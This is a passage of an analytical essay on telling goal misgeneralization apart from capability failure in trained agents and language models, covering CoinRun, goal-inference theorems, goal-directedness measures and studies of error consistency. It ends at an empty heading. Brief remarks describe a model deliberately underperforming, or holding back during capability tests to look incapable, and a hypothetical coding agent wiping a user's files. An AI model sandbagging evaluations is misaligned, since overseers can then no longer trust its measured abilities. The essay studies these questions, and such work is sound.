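The agent died or got stuck more often as Koch and colleagues added variety. This may be because fetching a coin from anywhere is harder than running to the right, so an agent with the intended goal has more chances to fail.

### Keys, gems and cheese

In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

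The agent also occasionally went after the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the level trying to collect them. If its goal was to collect keys, this was a mistake by its own standard, because the displayed keys can't be picked up. The agent therefore seems to have both a misgeneralized goal and a capability failure in pursuing it.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how much variety in training levels is enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. In one of their games, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner of a maze. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" can be told apart only in levels where the cheese is somewhere else. They varied the share of such levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With the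 standard training method, the mouse kept going to the corner until the share reached about 10%. The threshold was similar in their version of keys and chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the wrong goal was to go to the dish, 1% was enough.

Training levels that distinguish the two goals may not help if they are rare. Suppose scores on each level run from 0 to 1, and only 1% of the levels distinguish the goals. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 from its average score. Training rarely finds the best possible agent, so it can easily stop with a shortfall that small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that pick out the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. These methods usually chose the distinguishing levels more often, and the agents trained with them usually learned the intended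 goal from fewer examples.

They also checked that agents trained the standard way did well at the wrong goal on levels that distinguish it from the intended one, which makes incompetence an unlikely explanation. But they could check this only because they had a particular wrong goal in mind.

### Agents and devices

An agent that moves at random will also fail to collect coins, but we don't want to say that it is pursuing some peculiar goal. In 2021, Koch and colleagues dealt with this by using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. This excludes the goal of doing exactly what the agent does, which would make every output a success, because we can't use that goal to predict anything.

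Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later made the idea precise with a method from Laurent Orseau and others, which compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. An agent chooses actions because they lead to a goal. A device responds to whatever is in front of it according to a fixed table, much as a thermostat does. For each run τ, meaning the sequence of situations and actions in it, they calculate:

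p_agt(τ) = the probability of τ if an agent produced it, averaged over a list of possible goals

p_dev(τ) = the probability of τ if a device produced it, averaged over a list of possible tables

A trained system undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test runs.

The same researchers tried the calculation on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths went straight to the goal, and others went straight to where the goal used to be, like the agents in their maze experiments. To imitate a capability failure, the researchers also made paths that wandered at random for 50 steps unless they crossed a familiar route, which they then followed. The calculation classified these wandering paths as the work of a device.

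An agent might push against the same wall at every step. If it has a goal, that goal must be the square it is standing on, which is one of at most 400 squares, all equally likely beforehand. A device in this experiment follows a table that lists one move for each kind of square it may face. If there are four possible moves, a quarter of all tables make the device keep pushing when it faces a wall. The device explanation is therefore favored by roughly 100 to 1, so pushing against the wall doesn't count as goal misgeneralization.

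The margin depends on which devices and goals are on the two lists. The devices in the experiment could detect only the square they were facing. If the list included devices that could respond to their position on the grid, one whose table led it to the top right corner would explain the path there as well as a goal would. The result would then depend on how many devices and goals were listed.

The method assumes that agents take a random action some of the time, so an agent can make occasional mistakes and still count as pursuing its goal. But Smith's mistakes are not random. She drops every carry, so a method of this kind would favor the explanation that her goal is to add without carrying.

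### Being able to do what the designers wanted

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without requiring reinforcement learning, and their definition depends on what they mean by a capability. A model is capable of a task X in a setting Y if people can quickly tune it to do X well in Y, compared with teaching it X from scratch. The tuning might consist of a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. The model's behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing X if we can view it as doing X well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs if, in the test setting, three conditions hold:

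- the model's capabilities include those necessary for the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They call the account of capability provisional and do not require the model to represent its goal internally. They say their definition differs from Langosco and colleagues' mainly in the first condition, because they would count it as a capability failure when a model can't achieve the intended goal, however purposeful its behavior looks.

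The CoinRun agent seems to satisfy all three conditions. The evidence that it could get the coin comes from Armstrong and colleagues. They used a proprietary method that produced two guesses about what the reward had been for, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. They then trained the agent on the chosen guess for another 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the original training, and it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This tuning helped considerably, but the definition does not say whether 72% counts as doing the task well.

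The same agent does not always reach the end of the level. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues describe, it stays on the left, never goes near the monsters, and reaches neither the coin nor the end. This behaviour does not fit the goal of reaching the end, which explains what the agent does in the other levels. If we judge all the levels together, the agent has failed at that goal, but if we judge this level alone, it is just stuck.

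Shah and colleagues describe a clearer case of an agent that gets stuck. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count this as a capability failure. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner and was penalized repeatedly, which they count as goal misgeneralization.

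For their examples, Shah and colleagues require that the model do some "non-trivial task" nearly as well as possible. This excludes goals such as staying near the top of the map, which the stuck agent could otherwise be said to have achieved. But the requirement depends heavily on what counts as trivial, since staying in one place is a security guard's job.

### Competence at what?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as robustly capable only with respect to a given objective. So we need a candidate goal before we can use competence to distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from a failure, and the conclusion may depend on which candidate we choose.

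Armstrong and colleagues show their CoinRun agent at the end of a level, jumping indefinitely against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. If its goal was to reach the end of the level, it has succeeded and the jumping doesn't matter, but if its goal was to keep moving right, it is failing repeatedly. Koch and colleagues describe their own agent's goal in both ways. The two goals lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so the skill the agent shows on the way to the end is equally good evidence for either.

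Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star, so it was competently finding yellow things rather than gems. The researchers say this would be undesirable if the agent's makers wanted a gem collector, but the training did not show whether they did. Here we need to know more about what the makers wanted, as well as about the agent, before we can say that its goal misgeneralized.

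Competence can therefore support one candidate goal over another, but we can't derive the candidates from it, and more than one will usually fit. It is still useful evidence, because an agent that gets past a dozen monsters and stops at the wall is very unlikely to have got there by accident, whichever goal we attribute to it.

### Classifiers and language models

The test is easier to apply to an agent in a game, because we can watch it dodge monsters and separately see where it goes. A network that labels pictures only produces labels, so its abilities and its supposed goal show up in the same outputs. Koch and colleagues warn that the distinction is harder to draw in such cases.

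Their example is the adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but which makes a network give the wrong label. In 2021 they listed adversarial examples as capability failures, but in the later version of their paper they treat it as an open question whether these are bugs or features. The phrase refers to a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and others, who argued that networks learn patterns that people can't see but that do help predict the labels. On that view, if a network labels an altered picture of a cat "frog", the picture contains the pattern for "frog", and the label is correct by the standard the network learned. If adversarial examples are bugs, the network has mislabeled a picture of a cat.

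Shah and colleagues are more willing to attribute goals to classifiers. They suggest that the network that used snow to tell wolves from dogs had the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, whereas Buda and colleagues saw an error of justification. They suggest a similar misgeneralized goal for a network that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler.

They list the relevant capability in both cases as "image feature detection", but detecting features in general is much easier than detecting tumours. Their definition asks whether the network has the capabilities necessary for the intended goal. If a little extra training would make the ruler detector good at finding tumours, it has those capabilities. If it would have to learn about tumours from scratch, it has a capability failure, even though it is very good at finding rulers.

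Language models raise a different problem for the definition. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they asked for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Told that 6 was 6, it correctly answered 8. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. The model could clearly do the sum, and its behaviour fits this goal, so the definition applies. But the goal is probably little more than a pattern copied from ten examples.

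Shah has since remarked that language models in strange circumstances still look competent in some ways, but behave so oddly that it was hard to attribute any simple goal to them. Their behavior is therefore difficult to classify as either incompetence or pursuit of a different goal.

There is also the possibility that a model performs badly on purpose, in which case its apparent incapacity is part of pursuing a goal.

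### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

Researchers draw this distinction partly because the two kinds of failure can do different amounts of damage. Koch and colleagues argue that incompetence leads at worst to accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to brake, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly on the intended one. In Shah and colleagues' game with the spheres, an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that skilfully followed the wrong partner scored well below zero. Koch and colleagues' claim seems right as a tendency, although an incompetent agent running a power station could also do a lot of harm.

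Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a more practical reason for the distinction, which is that greater capability can fix one failure and worsen the other. They consider a system that plans with two learned components: a transition model, which predicts the result of an action, and a reward model, which estimates how good that result would be. A better transition model will help a system that fails because it predicts badly, but it will let a system with a biased reward model plan more competently towards the wrong result.

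This argument is convincing for systems built that way. It is less clear how to apply it to a system like the CoinRun agent, which has no separate component for predicting the future. Ngo and colleagues say that planning systems provide useful intuitions, and they want to extend the idea to networks that represent goals only implicitly.

Even in systems that plan explicitly, one remedy may address both failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets to themselves and then try to reach them. It calls the distinction between the failures a sensible abstraction for describing behaviour, but notes that to judge a target, an agent must know whether and how it could reach it, which depends on its capabilities. An agent that better recognizes impossible targets will choose fewer bad ones and waste less effort, so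 both kinds of failure become rarer. The CoinRun results also suggest a shared remedy, since more varied training levels are also the usual remedy for agents that can't cope with new levels.

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) doubts that we can usually tell the two failures apart outside the laboratory, because a system with a wrong goal is often also incompetent. A network that has learned to look for rulers will be bad at finding tumours once the pictures are more varied. Hadshar infers that systems with badly misgeneralized goals are unlikely to reach users, because developers will see that they don't work. Hadshar also found no real-world harm from goal misgeneralization, and notes that the known examples show how systems behave but not what goal, if any, they have learned.

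Hadshar is right that the two often occur together, but they are still different. In the ruler case, we can still ask whether the network can't find tumours or can but doesn't, and we can use the answer to judge how much retraining it needs. The inference about deployment is also weaker for a system that does most of its job well. A coding agent that clears out temporary files correctly on 10,000 machines will look competent to its developers, but it may delete someone's thesis on the next one.

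More recent evidence has done little to clarify or support goal misgeneralization as a category. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of eight worrying properties in models released up to mid-2025. They found a single, weakly positive result for goal misgeneralization and rated the property "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. They also complain that researchers define the property poorly and use the term for several different kinds of failure.

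## One policy, many goals: the proof that behaviour does not separate goals from errors

Researchers judged the CoinRun agent competent at reaching the end of the level because they already had that goal in mind and took its skilful running as a sign of what it was after. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour always requires some assumption of this kind. They had in mind inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people to learn what they want so that it can help them get it, but the proof applies to any agent.

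An agent's policy is what it does in every situation it could meet. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner is a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are a compatible pair if together they produce the observed policy.

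If the coding agent deletes a thesis, the fault may be in its planner (a capability failure) or in its reward function (a misgeneralized goal). In the first case, the reward function favours clearing temporary files, but the planner misreads folder names. In the second, the planner works perfectly, but the reward function favours wiping machines. Both combinations can produce exactly the same deletions.

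### An agent that always presses the right-hand button

An agent faces a machine with two buttons. The left button releases an apple and the right one a pear, and the agent always presses the right one. It may be rational and want pears. It may be perfectly anti-rational, always doing what it wants least, in which case it wants apples. Or it may have no preferences and just press the right button.

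A helper now takes over the machine and chooses a fruit for the agent. If the agent has a preference, the fruit it wants is worth 1 to it and the other is worth −1. Regret is the value of the best choice minus the value of the helper's choice.

| What the agent is really like | Loss if the helper gives a pear | Loss if it gives an apple | Average loss if it tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants pears | 0 | 2 | 1 |
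| Anti-rational, wants apples | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No preferences, presses right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A helper that assumes the agent is a rational pear-lover gives it a pear, which is the worst choice if the agent is anti-rational. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, half the maximum. No strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Tom Everitt and others that, whatever a helper does, its loss on some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible on any reward function.

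We could try swapping the fruits. If the agent keeps pressing right and now gets apples, it is not a rational pear-lover, but it could be a rational agent that wants to press the right-hand button or an anti-rational one that hates pressing it. If it switches to the left button and keeps getting pears, it could be rational and want pears, be anti-rational and want apples, or press whichever button gives a pear out of habit. We learn more about the policy from this test, but we still face the same choice between explanations.

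### Why knowing the whole policy does not help

For this reason Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the entire policy. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns the policy in question. So no amount of observed behaviour can rule out any goal.

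We can dismiss such an absurd-seeming planner as unlikely only if we already have a view about which planners are likely. In the button case there are three possible wants (pears, apples or neither), and a planner assigns one of two buttons to each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners. For each want, exactly four of the eight make an agent with that want press right. If all eight are equally likely, seeing the agent press right does not change the odds between pears and apples.

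### Why simplicity does not help either

When countless hypotheses fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a policy known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then show, in two steps, that three useless pairs are always among the simplest.

Start with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A program that contains this pair needs only a short extra instruction to produce the policy, since it just applies the planner to the reward function. From the policy, a few more instructions produce any of these pairs:

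- a planner that ignores rewards and returns the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

None of these pairs can be much longer than the simplest pair, because we built each one from it with a few instructions. They are the same three readings as in the button case: no preferences, perfect rationality and perfect anti-rationality.

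A similar trick works on the pair we would like to find. Suppose a planner and a reward function sensibly describe a person as wanting to be healthy but being bad at resisting cake. We can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it does anything else. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, but the new pair describes the person as wanting to be ill and being bad at it. The reversals add only a tiny amount of code, so simplicity barely distinguishes a goal from its exact opposite, and confusing those two is the most harmful mistake a helper could make.

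The length of "a few instructions" depends on the programming language, and someone could devise a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann can only require a reasonable language, and they admit that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. Counting running time as well as length changes little. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one can combine two useless pairs, using one in some situations and the other in the rest.

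The last part of their case is weaker, because they only conjecture that the sensible pair is a good deal more complex than the useless ones. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to include how biased that person is, and about what. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The useless pairs contain no such detail. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after an argument, so any particular judgement adds information that the behaviour does not contain.

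This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than its rivals. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may work by representing what the person wants and how they think. The useless pairs would then have to contain that program too, and would be slightly longer. This objection is fair, and the conjecture remains unproved. But the objection does less to rule out the reversed goal, because a program that picks the option with the lowest score is as short as one that picks the highest, and we can't tell from the program alone whether its scores stand for penalties or rewards. It is also weaker for a trained network, since gradient descent need not produce anything that divides neatly into wants and plans.

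### Assumptions that have to come from somewhere else

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add a "normative assumption", an assumption about the agent's goals or planning that observation alone cannot supply. They compare this to David Hume's claim that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is. People often agree about each other's goals and failings, so they must share some assumptions of this sort.

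An observer can assume that the agent is fully rational, or that it is noisily rational, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. The observer can also treat some goals as more probable than others beforehand, since few people want to be ill. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* adds the option of searching the agent's own program for one component that turns a history of events into a number and another that chooses actions based on that number. If the search finds both, it returns the first as the reward function. This rule is short even when the program is enormous, but it would find nothing in a human brain, and probably nothing in most trained networks.

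*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers labelling a few examples by hand, such as telling a learning system that a particular case of anchoring, the effect in the social security experiment, is a bias. Armstrong hopes that such labels might let the system use everything people have written about psychology. Without them, it can treat that writing as mere behaviour, as we treat a dishonest politician's speech. He also describes a pessimistic scenario in which biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate. He thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste.

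### Where the parallel with Kripke stops

Kripke's sceptic also grants every past answer and asks what favours one reading of them. Kripke rejects simplicity too, but for a different reason. He argues that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is already a fact for them to be about. The sceptic denies that there is one, so learning that plus is simpler than quus would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann use simplicity to choose and find that it gives poor results. Even if the simplest pair had always been the sensible one, that would not have answered the sceptic.

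The two arguments also allow different evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what we can infer from a policy, and facts about the agent's internals may well settle what the policy leaves open. The sceptic allows those facts as evidence too, but says they settle nothing. Armstrong denies that the theorem is a "radical skepticism" on which we can't really know anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate how facts about an agent's inner workings can help identify its goal. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better cards. If we could read her program, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour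 and calls if it is below half. Both programs call, but they clearly give Alice different goals.

They add that this works only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning really stands for the chance of winning. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it stand for that, much as he asked what you meant by "count". So inner evidence can answer the theorem, but only by relying on something that Kripke's argument puts in doubt. An engineer with a coding agent still has reason to rely on it, because she wants to know which of two explanations is right and doesn't need to rule out every other reading of the agent's variables.

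### Learning how an agent goes wrong

Later researchers have looked for believable assumptions that are still strong enough to be useful. Suppose a student allows a month for a paper that should take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or meant to be late. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from examples instead in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019).

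The researchers simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by a smaller reward nearby, and each type also had a version that made random mistakes. The researchers gave a network 8,000 demonstrations, from which it had to infer the rewards. They then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards.

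When 7,000 of the demonstrations came with the true rewards, the figure was 89.5%. When none did, it was 86.4% if the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and 2.6% if they skipped that step. Yet the version that skipped it was the best at predicting what the agents would do in new grids. For agents that planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves, against 63.6% for the version trained to imitate a perfect planner. Its figure was still 2.6% whichever type of agent it watched, as one would expect if its planner had learned to copy the behaviour and ignore the rewards, which is nearly the theorem's first useless pair.

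The successful versions assume that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that we know its goal in some of those tasks or that it is close to rational. For a trained network, the obvious tasks with a known goal are the ones it trained on, but the CoinRun agent got its reward from coins and seems to have pursued something else.

Approximate rationality is the more common assumption. For example, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a system that infers where people are going from their routes. It assumes they take something near the shortest path to a destination on a fixed list. "Strongly irrational or adversarial routing" would break the inference. *More Than Irrational* (2025) assumes that people choose rationally given poor memories and the false beliefs that result. That is plausible for forgetful people and might suit an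 agent that has lost track of an instruction. But an agent that deletes a thesis because it falsely believes the file is temporary is rational, and so is one that deletes it because it wants to wipe the machine, so an observer who assumes rationality still has to find out what the agent believed.

### Reading beliefs from the inside

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to cross a grid to a goal square, one move at a time, with the whole grid in view. They also trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction got roughly 70% of the squares right. It placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but showed the walls only vaguely.

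The researchers then checked the moves that were wrong on the real grid against the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of them were the best available moves on the reconstructed grid. If the reconstruction shows what the model believed, more than half of its bad moves were sensible attempts to reach the right goal on a wrong map, and an engineer would classify them as capability errors.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the probe reads out the model's beliefs. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstruction did (about 87% versus 82.5%), which is odd if the model was steering by the reconstruction. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the probe was too definite, since it had to pick one square for the goal when the model's information was imprecise. When they altered the model's internal activity directly, its moves changed only if they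 altered every layer at once. So the reconstruction correlates with the moves, but there is little evidence yet that one causes the other.

Their method also takes the goal from the prompt. In some grids they placed a key with no door to open. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves went towards it. They treat the key as a distraction, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. The model could equally have had a weak preference for keys, like the agent that hoarded them in the keys-and-chests game, and the probe was not built to distinguish these explanations.

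### Scoring how goal-directed an agent is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how strongly an agent's behaviour points to a given goal. They imagine agents pursuing that goal at every level of competence, from random to perfect, find the level that best predicts the real agent, and score how much better it predicts than pure chance does. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score is

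0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it both score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. The measure gives any goal and its opposite the same score, much as simplicity gave them nearly the same score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, which would be a small normative assumption.

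The score depends mostly on what the goal may be about. The agent that always presses the right-hand button scores 0.69 for getting pears while the pears stay on the right, but 0 if the fruits swap places at random. If we allow goals about the agent's own actions, it scores 0.69 for pressing right in either case, and any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation would score just as high for its own. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by leaving the agent's actions off the list of possible goals. They warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little for the same reason.

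*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) illustrates the same difficulty with a broken thermostat stuck at 20°, which seems to have the goal of keeping the room at 20°. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score only shows how well a chosen model fits the system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and doubt that anyone can settle such questions in general. They seem right about the finest distinctions, but we may still be able to learn something about coarser ones, such as whether an agent was trying to wipe a machine or tidy it.

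Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a measure by Everitt and others that bears directly on capability failures. Everitt and others first test an agent's abilities in controlled tasks, then calculate the best it could do on the real task with those abilities and compare that with how it actually does. An agent that does worse than this is not fully pursuing the goal, while one that does this well and still fails lacks the ability to succeed. This is close to what engineers want, provided the agent was trying during the ability tests, because an agent that held back there would look incapable.

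*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes only that a model of the world guides the agent. It works out the range of actions the agent might take in a new environment across all the world models consistent with its past behaviour, rather than trying to find the one right model.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure also models errors as random slips, so, like the comparison of agents and devices, it would assign Smith the goal of adding without carrying. Such methods attribute consistent behaviour to the goal and variation to error.

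## Inconsistent answers: whether randomness marks a mistake

Wittgenstein doubted that anyone can draw a precise line between steady behaviour, which we naturally put down to an agent's goal, and erratic behaviour, which we naturally put down to error. In section 143 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he writes that there is "no sharp distinction between a random mistake and a systematic one", and gives the example of a pupil learning to copy the numbers from 0 to 9. If the pupil writes figures down at random, the lesson can't go on. If he sometimes gets the order wrong, he differs from the random pupil only in how often he does it. If he copies every other number, or writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are almost tempted to say that he has understood wrong.

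Suppose a pupil writes 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. He may have slipped, or he may think that 4 comes before 3. If we asked him to write the numbers several more times and he swapped the 3 and the 4 every time, we would say he had learned them in the wrong order. If he swapped them four times out of ten, it would be hard to say what he had learned, and no particular number of swaps separates a slip from a rule.

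Wittgenstein also considers what the teacher might do about a systematic mistake. She might wean the pupil off it, like a bad habit, or accept his way of copying and teach him ours as a variant of it. The first response assumes that he was trying to copy our series and the second that he has a series of his own, although what he wrote is the same in both cases.

### Bias and variance

A pupil remembers his earlier attempts, so nobody can put the same question to him thirty times afresh. Developers can do this with a language model, and if sampling is on, its answers may differ. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues use this to measure how much of a model's error is random. They start from a standard formula in statistics:

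error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, and one that gives a new reading every time you step on it has variance. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence:

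error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means its errors are random.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model answers A seven times out of ten and B three times. Write A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), leaving out the options it never chose. Its average answer is then (0.7, 0.3), so

bias² = (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18

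variance = 0.7 × (0.3² + 0.3²) + 0.3 × (0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.42

error-incoherence = 0.42 / (0.18 + 0.42) = 0.70

If the model had answered B every time, the variance and the error-incoherence would both have been 0.

### Thirty answers to every question

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family. They used multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, along with 500 programming tasks and questions about matters such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. They collected 30 attempts at each question or task. In the multiple-choice tests, they took three answers to each of ten versions of the prompt, which had different worked examples.

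On every task and with every model, the share of error that came from variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the model's median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more random.

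Model size had a less regular effect. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions by how long one of the Qwen3 models reasoned about them. On the questions that needed the least reasoning, larger models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the questions that needed the most, larger models' errors were less consistent, because extra size reduced bias faster than variance.

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the pursuit of a wrong goal and variance with accidents. Their example of an accident is an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, causing a meltdown. They think their results suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like coherent pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about training models towards badly chosen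 goals.

The measurement is useful even if this reading is wrong, because developers can use it to identify which errors they can fix by asking again. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Voting has a similar effect. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer when it errs. If it is right 70% of the time, the majority of nine attempts will be right about 90% of the time, but if it is right 30% of the time, the majority will be right only about 10% of the time. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that actions in the world are often irreversible, and voting is no help once a coding agent has deleted a thesis.

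### Right seven times out of ten

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, re-examined the data behind these findings and objected to how the score treats models that are usually right. The calculation above uses squared distances, but the main results in *The Hot Mess of AI* define an answer's error as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right option. A model that answers with a single letter gives the other letters a probability of 0, which has no finite logarithm, so the software replaces 0 with one in a trillion. The error is then about 27.6 for each wrong answer and almost 0 for each right one.

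In this version, averaging the answers means multiplying their probabilities together and rescaling, which gives nearly all the weight to the most common answer. If A is correct and the model answered A seven times and B three times, its average answer is almost exactly A. The bias is therefore about 0, and the whole error of 0.3 × 27.6 = 8.3 counts as variance. If it answered A three times and B seven times, the error is 0.7 × 27.6 = 19.3. The variance is still 8.3, so its share of the error is 8.3/19.3 = 0.43.

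| Ten answers, when A is right | Error-incoherence with squared distances | Error-incoherence with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| A seven times, B three times | 0.70 | about 1 |
| A three times, B seven times | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| B ten times | 0 | 0 |

The model in the top row varies its answers as much as the one below it, but it gets a higher score because its usual answer is right. Graham and colleagues confirmed this by running invented answers through Hägele and colleagues' released code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125.

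The same thing happens when the scores for many questions are combined. The combined score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to that question, divided by the number of wrong answers. For example, two models might each attempt ten questions ten times. The weaker model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and gets each of the others right eight times out of ten. It gives 60 wrong answers, 10 of which differ from its usual answer, so it scores 0.17. The stronger model always answers four of those first five questions correctly, still always gives the same wrong answer to the fifth, and gets each of the other five right nine times out of ten. It gives 15 wrong answers, 5 of which differ from its usual answer, so it scores 0.33. The stronger model's score is twice as high even though it departs from its usual answer half as often.

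Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. But on all four other measures, the largest models were more consistent than the smallest in both families and in Llama 3.

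This seems to undermine the idea that larger models behave more randomly, but Hägele and colleagues had already disavowed part of that idea. Earlier in 2026, after other critics objected, they revised their summary to stress that they were measuring what errors look like, not how often they occur. One of them wrote in an online discussion that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Understood that way, a score of 1 is defensible for a model that is right eight times out of nine, since the ninth answer does look like a slip, but the score doesn't measure how erratic the model is.

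This objection applies less to the finding about long reasoning. Graham and colleagues raise it against single-letter answers, whereas the main tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini asked for a probability for every option. The flaw should also lower the score on harder questions, because models are less often right about them, but the score rose. The questions themselves may still explain the finding, because a long argument can probably make more of the options look plausible than a short one can.

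### Answers that contradict each other

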